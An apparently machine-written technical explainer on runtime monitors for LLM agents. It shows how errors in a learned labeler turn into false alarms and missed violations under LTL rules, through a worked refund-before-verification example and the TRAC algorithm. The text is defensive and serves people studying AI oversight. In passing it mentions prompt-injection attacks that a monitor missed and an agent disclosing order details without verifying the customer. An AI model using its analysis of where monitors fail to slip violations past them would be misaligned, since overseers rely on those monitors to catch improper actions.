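# How monitor guarantees degrade when a learned classifier labels the events

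## What a monitor guarantees, and on what condition

Runtime verification means checking a system while it runs. An engineer states a rule in a formal language, so its meaning is exact. A program called a monitor then reads what the system does step by step and reports whether the system has broken the rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart contrast this with model checking in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. Model checking examines every possible run of a system and therefore needs a precise description of it. A monitor examines only the run that is happening, so it also works on a black box, a system whose insides nobody can inspect.

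That makes monitors attractive for products built on large language models (LLMs), which most companies buy from someone else and can only observe from outside. But a monitor's mathematical guarantee of a correct verdict holds only if the events it reads are correct. When the system produces free text, a classifier or a second language model first has to turn the text into events, and it sometimes gets them wrong.

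### The parts of a monitor

As an example, a company could use an LLM agent to chat with customers and grant refunds, with the rule that the agent must not grant a refund before the customer's identity is verified. Each conversation runs for 50 turns, where a turn is one customer message plus the agent's reply. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, where the agent must confirm the user's ID by email, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. In one test case, an agent looked up an order and disclosed its details to a customer without this check, even though a guardrail model was checking the agent's output.

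The trace is the sequence of steps the monitor reads, here the 50 turns. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one step. The refund rule uses two propositions. *Verified* is true at a turn when the agent successfully checks who the customer is, and *refund* is true at a turn when the agent grants a refund. At each step the monitor receives the set of propositions that are true there, which is empty for most turns. The labeler decides which propositions go into the set (formal papers call it a labeling function). The specification is the rule, and the verdict is what the monitor outputs about the trace so far.

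The monitor turns labels into a verdict by tracking the status of the rule. It can use an automaton, which is a fixed set of states and transitions, or a procedure that rewrites the rule after every step.

### Rules about time, and three verdicts

Most specifications in this field use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) and adds operators that refer to later steps:

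- G *p*, "always *p*": *p* holds now and at every later step.
- F *p*, "eventually *p*": *p* holds now or at some later step.
- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*": *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that.
- X *p*, "next *p*": *p* holds at the following step.

In this notation the refund rule reads

(¬*refund* U *verified*) ∨ G ¬*refund*

or, in words, no refund until a verification, or no refund at all. The second half is there for the customer who only wants to ask about shipping times. "Until" requires its right-hand side to happen at some point, so without the second half a conversation with neither a verification nor a refund would count as a breach. If both events fall in the same turn, the formula treats the turn as compliant, and a company that cares about the order within a turn has to cut the trace into smaller steps.

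LTL formulas are true or false of infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. A finite trace is "violated" if no continuation could obey the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would obey it, and "undecided" otherwise. They consider two truth values misleading here because a tester needs to know whether a rule has really been met or could still be violated.

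In Bauer and colleagues' worked example, no thread in a C++ program should start before initialization has finished, which they write as ¬*spawn* U *init*. The monitor starts in an undecided state and stays there until one of the events occurs. If *init* occurs, it moves to "satisfied"; if *spawn* occurs without *init*, it moves to "violated". It never leaves either of those states. Replacing *spawn* with *refund* and *init* with *verified* gives the refund monitor, since the extra half of the refund rule changes none of the verdicts during a run. Bauer and colleagues prove that a monitor built by their method gives exactly the three-valued verdict on every finite trace, so it reports a violation as soon as one is certain.

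Some rules never get a verdict. "Every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation", G(*refund* → F *confirmation*), stays undecided forever because a confirmation could always still arrive. Of 97 LTL formulas that Bauer and colleagues took from a collection of real specifications, 43 produced a monitor whose only state is undecided. Conversations do end, however, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite traces in which an obligation still open at the end of the session counts as a failure. Unlike this confirmation rule, the refund rule does not need the finite-trace version, because any conversation that breaks it does so at a particular turn. Logicians call such a rule a safety property, and for these rules the running and final verdicts agree about violations.

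### The refund rule by hand

The rewriting method goes by the name of progression. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, describe it as splitting a formula into what the current step must fulfill and what remains for the future. Write P(φ, σ) for the result of rewriting the formula φ after a step whose set of true propositions is σ. The rules that matter here are:

- P(*p*, σ) is true if *p* is in σ, and false if it is not.
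- P(¬φ, σ) = ¬P(φ, σ), and "or" and "and" likewise pass the rewriting on to their parts.
- P(G φ, σ) = P(φ, σ) ∧ G φ.
- P(φ U ψ, σ) = P(ψ, σ) ∨ (P(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Here are the first four turns of a conversation that goes well.

| Turn | What happens | Labels | Rule after the turn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer reports a broken camera and wants the money back | none | unchanged | undecided |
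| 2 | Agent asks for name and zip code | none | unchanged | undecided |
| 3 | Customer answers, agent finds the matching account | *verified* | true | satisfied |
| 4 | Agent grants the refund | *refund* | true | satisfied |

At turn 1 the set σ is empty, so *verified* becomes false and ¬*refund* becomes true. The "until" half turns into false ∨ (true ∧ (¬*refund* U *verified*)), which simplifies to the original "until". The "always" half is also unchanged. At turn 3 *verified* becomes true, which makes the "until" half true and with it the whole formula. Nothing is left to check after that, so the refund at turn 4 does not change the result.

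Now suppose the agent gives in and grants the refund at turn 2. *Verified* and ¬*refund* are both false, so the "until" half becomes false ∨ (false ∧ …), which is false. The "always" half also becomes false. The verdict is therefore "violated", and it stays that way even if the agent runs a correct identity check at turn 3.

### Where the labels come from

The table takes the third column for granted. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the system emits.

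If the agent acts through tool calls (structured requests to other software, with a named function and named arguments), a few lines of ordinary code can often fill in the column. Kamath and colleagues write their τ-bench rule this way. Before the agent may call the function that fetches an order, it must have called the function that finds a user by email. That earlier call must have returned without an error, the user it returned must own the order, and the order must exist. The code checks each condition by comparing stored values. Xiao and colleagues build their whole system, ContrAgent, on tests of this kind, with "no model in the loop". In one of their examples, a policy requires approval before any refund and caps refunds at $42. When an agent with approval proposes a $50 refund, the monitor compares the two amounts and rejects the call before it executes.

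Such a test cannot determine what a passage of text means. Xiao and colleagues tested their monitor on recorded attacks in which an attacker had hidden instructions in the data that an agent reads. Of the attacks the monitor missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of those took effect in the agent's written reply. On a second benchmark, which asks whether an agent behaved unsafely, they describe the missed cases as "semantic rather than procedural". ContrAgent does have a predicate that matches the agent's output against a text pattern, and this test is deterministic. But the label can still be wrong, because a pattern that looks for "verified" also matches "I have not verified your account yet".

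An agent that writes "you'll have the full amount back by Friday" has promised a refund, whether or not it has called a payment function. Companies may have to answer for such statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada responsible for false statements by its chatbot. Verification can also happen entirely in text, as when the agent asks for the last four digits of a card in the chat and replies "great, that matches". A labeler can't interpret that reply without the earlier turns. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) explains that traditional monitoring assumes the propositions are observable, whereas a single output of a language model may reveal them only in part, so the labeler often needs the conversation history.

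### TRAC and its soundness theorem

Alamdari and colleagues propose an algorithm, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), that uses a learned model to label events and formal logic to reason about their order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system with the same arrangement. The system, TemporalGuard, treats a conversation with an LLM as a trace, turns the messages into propositions, and checks rules written in past-time LTL.

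TRAC starts from an LTL formula and a labeler. At each step it passes the next input to the monitored model and collects the output. It then applies the labeler to all inputs and outputs so far to get a set of propositions, and uses that set to rewrite the formula by progression. If the formula has become false, TRAC reports "violated"; if it has become true, "satisfied"; otherwise it reports that neither has happened yet. Whenever the formula changes, TRAC also stores the step number, the input, the output, the labels and the new formula, so that a person can later trace how it reached the verdict. TRAC uses progression rather than an automaton partly because progression keeps the rules separate and readable, so TRAC can report which one was broken, and an operator can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything.

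The labeler can be almost anything, including a classifier, a unit test, human feedback, or a suitably prompted language model. The soundness theorem, however, assumes a perfect labeler, which assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones. Under that assumption, if TRAC reports "violated", no continuation of the conversation can satisfy the rule, and if it reports "satisfied", no continuation can violate it.

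The proof relies on a theorem of Bauer and Falcone, which rests on a lemma about a single step. A trace that begins with the event σ and continues with *w* obeys φ if and only if *w* obeys the rewritten formula P(φ, σ). So if P(φ, σ) is "false", no *w* can obey it, and the rule is violated whatever events follow. Repeating the step along the trace gives the theorem. Bauer and Falcone prove the lemma by induction on the structure of the formula. The cases for operators such as "not", "or", "always" and "until" use only the operator's meaning and the assumption that the lemma holds for the smaller parts. The labels come in only when the formula is a single proposition *p*, the one case where the event itself matters. That case uses the fact that *p* is true at this step exactly when *p* is a member of σ.

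For Bauer and Falcone that is true by definition. Their motivating example is a car that warns about unfastened seat belts, and one of the propositions is *pressure_sensor_1_high*. A heavy bag on the seat may produce the same reading as a passenger, but the proposition is still true because it describes only the sensor's reading. In TRAC, σ is the output of the labeler, while *verified* is supposed to be a fact about the conversation. "*Verified* is in σ" and "the agent verified the customer" are therefore different statements, and the assumption of a perfect labeler makes them equivalent.

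Part of the theorem holds even without the assumption of a perfect labeler. The induction works for any sequence of sets, whatever their source, so "violated" always means that no continuation of the *reported labels* could obey the rule. This rules out mistakes in reasoning about order and timing, but it guarantees nothing about what happened between the agent and the customer. The assumption is an idealization, since every language model that Alamdari and colleagues tried as a labeler made errors.

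Progression also has a weakness unrelated to labels. It recognizes a violation only when the formula simplifies to "false", and some formulas that can no longer be satisfied don't simplify that far. Bauer and colleagues give the example G(*p* ∨ F false), which is equivalent to G *p*. A step without *p* violates the rule, but the rewriting leaves "F false" in the formula, and the verdict stays undecided unless the program can reduce "eventually false" to "false". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this incompleteness and cite Bauer and Falcone's view that such cases rarely occur in real specifications. The hand calculation shows that it cannot happen with the refund rule. So if the formula correctly expresses what the company means, every wrong verdict on a refund conversation results from at least one wrong label.

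In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) suggests a way to combine language models with monitors without giving up correctness. The models may help predict what a system will do next, and when a prediction looks unreliable, the monitor discards it and falls back on classical monitoring. This works because the monitor can run without predictions. The same fallback is harder to use when a model labels text, because a monitor that discards the labels has no events left to process.

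### Wrong labels and wrong verdicts

A labeler can make two kinds of error about a proposition. It produces a spurious label when it reports the proposition at a step where it is false, for instance *verified* at a turn where the agent only asked for a name. It misses a label when it fails to report the proposition at a step where it is true. We write α for the rate of spurious labels per step and β for the rate of missed labels per occurrence of the proposition. The two rates have different denominators. In a 50-turn conversation with one identity check, a spurious *verified* could appear at 49 turns, while the labeler could miss a real one at only one turn. The TRAC theorem assumes a perfect labeler, which means that α and β are both zero for every proposition in the rule.

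A confusion matrix shows both rates. For each true class, this table lists how often the classifier reports each class. The one below uses invented figures for 1,000 hand-checked turns.

| | Labeler reports *verified* | Labeler does not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent verified the customer (40 turns) | 36 | 4 |
| Agent did not (960 turns) | 12 | 948 |

Here β is 4 out of 40, or 10%, and α is 12 out of 960, or 1.25%. The labeler is right on 98.4% of all turns, yet it misses one verification in ten. A table with more than two classes is more informative. For example, one that separates successful checks from failed ones shows whether the labeler tends to mistake a failed check for a successful one, which is a much worse error for this rule than confusing two kinds of small talk.

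Label errors concern single steps, while verdict errors concern whole traces. A false alarm is a verdict of "violated" on a trace that obeys the specification. A missed violation is the absence of that verdict on a trace that breaks it, whether the monitor returns "satisfied" or remains undecided. A label error may cause either kind of verdict error or neither. If the labeler misses the identity check in a conversation where nobody asks for money, the verdict stays undecided instead of turning to "satisfied", and no false alarm results. If it misses the same check in a conversation that later contains a proper refund, the monitor raises a false alarm. A spurious *verified* at turn 1 permanently sets the verdict to "satisfied", so the monitor doesn't report an unverified refund at turn 30.

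Alamdari and colleagues were aware that one bad label can settle a verdict permanently. They offer a variant, TRAC with Reset, which restores the original formula after every "violated" or "satisfied" and continues monitoring. This lets an auditor count how often an agent breaks a rule instead of learning only that it once did. With a rule like this one, however, resetting after "satisfied" can produce a false violation. In the well-behaved conversation above, the verification at turn 3 produces "satisfied" and the reset brings back the full rule. The monitor then treats the refund at turn 4 as unverified and reports a violation, although every label is correct. Resetting only after violations avoids this.

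Some verdicts also don't require a perfect labeler. The refund monitor reports a violation only when the labels contain a *refund* with no *verified* before it or at the same turn. If the labeler never invents a refund and never misses a verification, that refund is real and nobody verified the customer in time, so the alarm is correct. Overlooking refunds or inventing verifications can only hide violations. Those errors matter to a company that wants to catch every improper refund, but not to one that only needs its alarms to be correct.

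## How label errors turn into false alarms and missed violations

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a faultless detector as one that raises an alarm at most D steps after every fault and never raises one on a fault-free run. Suppose a labeler occasionally reports a refund at a turn where none took place. A conversation with a real unverified refund at turn 30 and a harmless one with a spurious *refund* label at turn 30 can then have the same labels. The monitor must give both the same verdict, so it fails one of the two conditions whatever its design. How often it errs depends on the rule as much as on the labeler.

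The first formulas below assume that label errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the probability of an error at another. Real errors often persist over several steps, so later formulas drop this assumption. Unless otherwise stated, the examples use a 50-turn conversation with α = 1% and β = 10% for every proposition.

### Rules about a single event

Under the rule that an agent never discloses another customer's address, G ¬*p*, a single spurious label is enough to raise a false alarm in a conversation that obeys the rule. If the labeler produces a spurious label on each turn with probability α, it gets through all n turns without one with probability (1 − α)^n, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − α)^n. A labeler that is right on 99% of harmless turns (α = 1%) therefore raises a false alarm in 39.5% of harmless 50-turn conversations. At α = 0.1% the rate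 falls to 4.9%, close to nα, which is a good approximation when nα is small.

Missed violations are much rarer with this rule. If the agent discloses an address m times, the monitor raises no alarm only if the labeler misses every disclosure and adds no spurious label to the other n − m events, which has probability β^m (1 − α)^(n−m). That is 6.1% for one disclosure and 0.6% for two.

For the opposite rule, that *p* must happen at least once before the conversation ends, the formulas for false alarms and missed violations are swapped. If an agent is required to mention a cancellation fee and does so, the monitor raises a false alarm only if the labeler overlooks every mention. If the agent never mentions the fee, a single spurious label is enough to hide the violation, and the probability of at least one is again 39.5%.

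A rule that requires *p* at every step is the most prone to false alarms, because the labeler has to recognize *p* n times in a row. With a miss rate of β per step, the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − β)^n, or 99.5% in the standard example. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) calculates such rates for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Once per second, its detector reports whether the pipeline is in view, and it errs 10% of the time in either direction. One monitor requires the pipeline to be in view at eleven consecutive readings, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9^11 = 68.6%. With a miss rate of 1% per reading, the false-alarm rate drops to 10.5%. The researchers call the original error rates unacceptably high for a safety-critical monitor and say the finding surprised them.

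### Deadlines and chains

A rule that connects two events, such as "every refund is followed by a confirmation within d turns", is exposed to errors in labeling either event. The monitor reports an unconfirmed refund only if the labeler recognizes the refund and adds no spurious confirmation in the next d turns. The chance of missing the violation is 1 − (1 − β)(1 − α)^d, where β is the chance that the labeler misses a refund and α is the chance per turn that it adds a spurious confirmation. This is 14.4% for a deadline of 5 turns and 26.4% for a deadline of 20. A longer deadline gives the agent more time to confirm, but it also leaves more turns in which a spurious confirmation can cancel a justified alarm.

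False alarms under this rule come from two sources. The labeler may miss the confirmation of a real refund, which causes a false alarm in 8.6% of conversations with one refund and one confirmation at d = 5. It may also report a refund that never happened, which nobody will have confirmed. This causes a false alarm in about 35% of conversations with no refunds.

The second monitor in Ruchkin and colleagues' study follows the same pattern. It raises an alarm if the vehicle loses sight of the pipeline and does not find it again within ten seconds, so one false sighting in that window suppresses the alarm. They give a missed-alarm rate of 65.1% when the detector's false-sighting rate is 10%, and 9.6% when it is 1%. Those figures match a calculation with ten readings, but their formula also counts the reading at which the vehicle loses the pipeline. With eleven readings, the rates are 68.6% and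 10.5%.

Longer chains of events make detection harder still. To explain progression, Alamdari and colleagues use the rule that something must be picked up and later put down. Once the labels contain *pickup*, the formula shrinks to "eventually *putdown*". If the labeler misses the pickup, the formula does not shrink, and the *putdown* that follows does not satisfy it. The labeler has to report every event in the chain, so with k events that each occur once, the monitor recognizes the chain with probability (1 − β)^k. At β = 10% that is 73% for three events, 59% for five and 35% for ten. These figures are approximate because a spurious label can replace a missed one, and an event that occurs several times gives the labeler more chances to catch it.

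An unrecognized chain causes a false alarm if the rule requires the chain and a missed violation if the rule forbids it. A rule might forbid an agent from opening a customer's record, copying the card number and then writing to an outside address. When none of the events in a forbidden chain of k events happened, a false alarm requires k spurious labels in the right order, so its probability falls from 39.5% for one event to 8.9% for two and 1.4% for three. There is much less protection when the agent has innocently completed part of the chain. If the first event of a two-event chain happens at turn 1 and is labeled correctly, a false alarm requires only one spurious label in the remaining 49 turns, which has a probability of 38.9%.

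The table lists the formulas, where m is the number of times *p* really occurs and j is the number of steps at which *p* is false. In the last three rows, each event occurs at most once.

| Rule | False alarm, if the trace obeys the rule | Missed violation, if the trace breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| *p* never happens | 1 − (1 − α)^n | β^m (1 − α)^(n−m) |
| *p* happens at least once | β^m (1 − α)^(n−m) | 1 − (1 − α)^n |
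| *p* holds at every step | 1 − (1 − β)^n | α^j (1 − β)^(n−j) |
| *q* follows *p* within d steps | (1 − β_p) β_q (1 − α_q)^(d−1) | 1 − (1 − β_p)(1 − α_q)^d |
| k events never happen in this order | chance of k or more spurious labels in n steps | 1 − (1 − β)^k |
| no *r* before *v*, with *r* at step u | β_v (1 − β_r)(1 − α_v)^(u−1) | 1 − (1 − β_r)(1 − α_v)^u |

The deadline and ordering rows don't account for spurious *p* and *r* labels, which add false alarms and sometimes trigger an alarm for a violation the monitor would otherwise miss. For the forbidden chain, the first formula applies when none of the events happened, and the second applies when no spurious label fills a gap.

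### What an event does in the rule

The last row is the refund rule, for which the monitor is much more likely to miss late violations than early ones, even with the same labeler. Suppose an agent grants a refund at turn 40 without ever verifying the customer. If the labeler wrongly outputs *verified* at any of the 39 earlier turns, the monitor moves to "satisfied" and misses the refund. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^39, or about 32%. (Including turn 40 raises it to 33%, because the formula accepts a verification in the same turn as the refund.) If the refund comes at turn 5, the probability from the four earlier turns is only 3.9%.

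Whether a label error hides violations or causes false alarms depends on how the rule uses the proposition. Rewrite the rule so that "not" appears only directly in front of propositions, and replace "if *p* then *q*" with "not *p*, or *q*". In the refund rule *verified* then appears without a negation and *refund* with one. Making *verified* true at an extra step can only help a trace satisfy the rule, and making *refund* true at an extra step can only hurt. This gives four cases:

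| Label error | Proposition without negation (*verified*) | Proposition with negation (*refund*) |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | can only hide a violation | can only cause a false alarm |
| Missed | can only cause a false alarm | can only hide a violation |

Under some rules, either the presence or the absence of the same event can cause a violation. For example, a rule might require every refund to come with a ledger entry in the same turn, and every ledger entry to come with a refund. If the classifier misses either event or reports one that didn't happen, the monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a violation.

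A company can use the table to decide where to set the labeler's threshold for each proposition. If requiring very strong evidence for *verified* lowers α to 0.1%, the chance of missing the improper refund at turn 40 drops from 32% to 3.8%. The stricter threshold also raises β for *verified*, which causes more false alarms about proper refunds.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) found the same tradeoff in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, which studies a simulated car that must stop beside a sidewalk if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. Tuning the classifier to overlook fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for an empty sidewalk. They conclude that a classifier tuned to maximize only precision or only recall (the share of real pedestrians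 it reports) cannot meet all the requirements.

### A general method

For rules that don't fit one of these shapes, an engineer can calculate the error rates with a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Badithela and colleagues build such a chain from a confusion matrix. For each state of the car and each class the classifier might report, their algorithm looks up the controller's next move and adds the matching entry of the confusion matrix to the probability of that move. Standard software then computes the probability that the chain satisfies an LTL rule.

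In one of the paper's cases, the classifier recognizes a pedestrian 10 times out of 15, reports some other object 2 times and reports an empty sidewalk 3 times. A car that starts at top speed brakes in time only if its first nine readings are "pedestrian" or "object" and the last is "pedestrian". The probability of such readings is (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9% (the paper gives 0.895, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point).

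In that model a wrong reading changes what the car does. A passive monitor's wrong labels leave the conversation as it was and change only the monitor's own state. The chain therefore has to follow two copies of the monitor, one that reads the true events and one that reads the reported labels. This extends a standard construction, the product of a Markov chain with a rule's automaton, which *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) also uses. The calculation needs the monitor's automaton, a model of how often each event occurs, and a confusion matrix. It goes as follows:

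1. Put all the probability on the pair in which both copies are in their initial state.
2. For each pair of states, go through every possible set of true events and every set of labels the labeler could report for it. Multiply the probability of the events by the matching entry of the confusion matrix.
3. Move the first copy according to the true events and the second according to the labels, and add the product to the probability of the resulting pair.
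4. Repeat for each step of the trace.
5. At the end, add up the pairs in which only the second copy is in "violated" (false alarms) and those in which only the first copy is (missed violations). Divide the first sum by the probability that a trace obeys the rule and the second by the probability that it breaks it.

A monitor with s states gives at most s² pairs. If the event model has its own states, for instance because angry customers ask for refunds more often, each pair must also include the conversation's current state in that model.

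The confusion matrix here has a row for each combination of propositions. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, define such a "proposition-labeled" matrix alongside the usual one with object classes. With ten propositions the full matrix has 1,024 rows, too many to fill in from hand-checked examples. An option that needs fewer examples is to estimate one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate per proposition, as *RM-VLM* (2026) does for a model that labels images, and to multiply them. Multiplying assumes that errors about different propositions are independent.

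### The refund rule as a worked case

The refund monitor has three states: undecided (U), satisfied (S) and violated (V). Write SV for the pair in which the true state is "satisfied" and the reported state is "violated". The numbers below are invented. Until the agent has verified the customer, each turn brings a verification with probability 10%, an unverified refund with probability 1%, and neither with probability 89%. After a verification, each turn brings a refund with probability 2%. After an unverified refund, nothing more happens. The labeler has this confusion matrix:

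| True event | Reports nothing | Reports *verified* | Reports *refund* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Verification | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Refund | 10% | 0% | 90% |

These two sets of numbers determine where each pair goes in one turn (in percent):

| From | UU | US | UV | SU | SS | SV | VU | VS | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UU | 87.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
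| US | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| UV | 0 | 0 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.24 | 0.98 | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining four pairs never change, because both copies have reached a permanent verdict. The pair moves from UU to SU if the agent verifies the customer (10%) and the labeler misses it (10%), which has a probability of 1%. From SU, a false alarm occurs if the labeler reports a real refund (2% × 90%) or a spurious one (98% × 1%), for a total probability of 2.78%.

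After one turn the probabilities are simply the UU row. After two turns, SV has received 10% of the 0.89% in UV and 2.78% of the 1% in SU, about 0.12% in total. Repeating this up to turn 50 gives:

| True state | Reported undecided | Reported satisfied | Reported violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Satisfied | 1.62% | 78.20% | 10.82% |
| Violated | 0.34% | 0.85% | 7.88% |

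The agent breaks the rule in 9.1% of conversations, and the monitor misses 13.1% of those violations. It also raises a false alarm in 12.0% of the conversations where the agent obeys the rule.

False alarms occur in 10.9% of all conversations, 7.9% because the labeler reported a refund that didn't exist and 3.0% because it missed a verification before a real refund. The labeler is ten times as likely to miss a given verification as to report a refund at a given empty turn, but the conversation contains many empty turns and only one verification. An engineer who looked only at the confusion matrix would probably try to fix the missed verifications first.

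One can also skip the model and count the monitor's errors directly on hand-checked traces. Ruchkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 73 simulated missions. With all the data, their formulas, which use measured detector errors, estimated the true missed-alarm rate about as accurately as direct counting did (typical errors were 0.015 for the formulas and 0.013 for counting). With little data, the formulas were more accurate. Counting missed violations requires traces that contain violations, which may be rare. Errors on single events are easier to collect, and the same measurements can be reused for a new rule.

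### A bound that needs no independence

If the monitor itself makes no mistakes, a wrong verdict requires at least one wrong label. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. So

P(wrong verdict) ≤ the sum of P(wrong label) over all steps and all propositions in the rule.

A proposition that is true at m of n steps contributes (n − m)α + mβ to the union bound. The error rates must hold for the kind of trace in question, and a labeler measured on ordinary customers may do worse on people who are trying to trick the agent.

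When label errors are very rare, the bound is only slightly higher than the probability calculated by assuming independent errors. For "*p* never happens" over 50 turns, the bound is 5% at α = 0.1%, compared with 4.9% under independence. At α = 1%, it is 50%, compared with 39.5%. Over 100 turns at α = 1%, the bound reaches 100% and is uninformative, while the probability under independence is 63%. The bound becomes uninformative sooner for the refund rule because that rule has two propositions. With one verification and one refund in 50 turns, it is 2 × (49 × 1% + 10%) = 118%. Keeping it below 5% would require the labeler to average fewer than one mistake in 2,000 labels.

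Leaving out labels that can't affect the verdict makes the bound much tighter. Suppose the agent verifies the customer at turn 3 and grants the refund at turn 4. A false alarm then requires either a spurious *refund* at turn 1 or 2 or a missed *verified* at turn 3, because otherwise the verdict is "satisfied" from turn 3 on. The bound on the probability of a false alarm is therefore 2 × 1% + 10% = 12%, however long the conversation continues.

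Assuming that labeling errors are independent can make the estimated rate of wrong verdicts too high or too low. For "*p* never happens", one error makes the verdict wrong, and further errors don't change it. If a labeler with a 1% error rate per turn gets either all 50 turns of a conversation wrong or none, the false-alarm rate is also only 1%. Ruchkin and colleagues tested the assumption by making the detector's errors depend on its last five outputs. With the strongest dependence, the formula that assumes independence overstated the missed-alarm rate by more than 0.1. They note that the assumption gives a safe upper estimate for their two monitors.

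That does not hold when several errors have to coincide. If an agent discloses an address three times, independent errors hide all three disclosures with probability at most 0.1%. But a labeler that doesn't recognize how this agent writes addresses will miss all three, which can raise the probability to as much as 10%. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found a related problem in agents that had to infer the state of an automaton from noisy labels. Updating the estimate as if the labels were independent performed poorly overall, while a version that accounted for how the propositions depended on each other over time was much more robust.

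### Verdicts that nobody can withdraw

The false-alarm rate for "*p* never happens" grows with n because "violated" is permanent. At α = 1% it is 63% after 100 steps, 87% after 200 and 99% after 500. For any α above zero, a monitor that runs long enough on a system where *p* never happens will almost certainly end in "violated".

According to *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), a monitor can safely give a final verdict only if its information guarantees that the verdict will never change. Labels from a learned classifier can't guarantee this for the conversation itself.

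A permanent verdict also prevents the monitor from detecting further violations, even if the verdict is correct. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) shows this with a rule about a continuous signal. The classical monitor detected the first violation just after time 15 and then never changed its output, so it did not report the system's recovery at around time 17 or its four further violations.

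The reset that Alamdari and colleagues added to TRAC works well for the rule "*p* never happens", because a false alarm at turn 5 no longer prevents the monitor from reporting a real disclosure at turn 30. At α = 1%, an auditor should expect about 500 false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations of 50 turns, so 700 alarms in another set of that size would point to real violations, although the reset does not make any single alarm more reliable.

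With the refund rule, only "violated" should trigger the reset, because a reset after "satisfied" erases the record of a genuine verification. Even then, a false *verified* label at turn 1 switches the monitor off for the rest of the conversation. Resetting after violations can also turn one labeling error into several false alarms. If the labeler misses the verification at turn 3 and the agent then grants three proper refunds, the monitor can raise three false alarms instead of the one it would raise without a reset.

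Changing the rule can also reduce missed violations. If the rule required a verification within the ten turns before each refund, a spurious *verified* could hide an unverified refund only if it occurred in those ten turns. For the refund at turn 40, the probability of this would be 9.6% instead of 32%, but the agent would have to verify some customers twice. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest a similar change for their vehicle, which could count the pipeline as lost when it is out of view for two out of three seconds, so that a single wrong reading would not decide the result.

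### Alarms that are right for the wrong reason

A spurious label can also produce a correct verdict. Take again the unverified refund at turn 40, with the confusion matrix from the worked case. In 1,000 such conversations, the monitor's fate at turn 40 is on average as follows:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| A spurious *verified* came first and hid the refund | 273 |
| A spurious *refund* came first and raised an alarm | 273 |
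| The labeler reported the real refund | 409 |
| The labeler missed the real refund | 45 |

Comparing only the final verdicts with the truth credits the monitor with at least 682 detections, but in 273 of them the alarm went off before the agent had done anything wrong. This share is smaller in the 50-turn chain because most unverified refunds there happen early, but 11% of the correct alarms are still based on a refund that never happened.

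This matters most when a person reviews the alarms, because the step TRAC stores as evidence is innocent in this case. A reviewer who reads only that turn will dismiss the alarm and miss the real violation at turn 40. If the alarm is supposed to stop the agent, it stops a conversation in which no violation has happened yet.

Scoring alarms by when they occur avoids the false credit, but it requires deciding how close an alarm must be to a true event to count as correct. *Statistical Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Sequences* (2020) shows that allowing some tolerance around the true events leads to a different confusion matrix than allowing it around the alarms, and that some of the usual measures become uninformative with either method.

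### Several rules at once

Companies usually have more than one rule. Alamdari and colleagues check 27 constraints on the same trace in one of their test environments, a delivery planning problem. If each constraint had a false-alarm rate of 2% and the alarms were independent, 42% of fully compliant traces would trigger at least one false alarm.

The alarms won't be independent, because rules share propositions. One rule requires package 2 to be delivered before package 1, and another requires package 3 to be delivered before package 2. If the labeler misses the delivery of package 2, the monitor may raise a false alarm under the first rule when package 1 arrives. Under the second rule, the same missed label may hide that package 3 came too late. So there is no safe direction in which to tune the labeler for this proposition. The sum bound handles shared propositions better, since all verdicts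 are right if all labels are right. Adding a rule that uses only existing propositions does not increase the bound on the chance that at least one verdict is wrong.

TRAC can track the rules separately or join them with "and" into one formula. Both methods find the first violation when the labels are perfect, but joining is riskier when they are noisy, because a false alarm under one rule makes the whole formula false and ends the monitoring of all the others. Resetting the joined monitor after an alarm can cause another false alarm. Suppose a company joins the refund rule to a rule against disclosing addresses. The agent verifies the customer at turn 3, and a spurious *disclosure* label at turn 10 resets both rules. The reset erases the record of the verification, so the monitor raises a second false alarm when the agent grants a proper refund at turn 20. If the monitor tracks the two rules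 separately and resets each only after its own violations, the refund rule stays satisfied and the second alarm doesn't occur.

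## Perception-error models from autonomous vehicles

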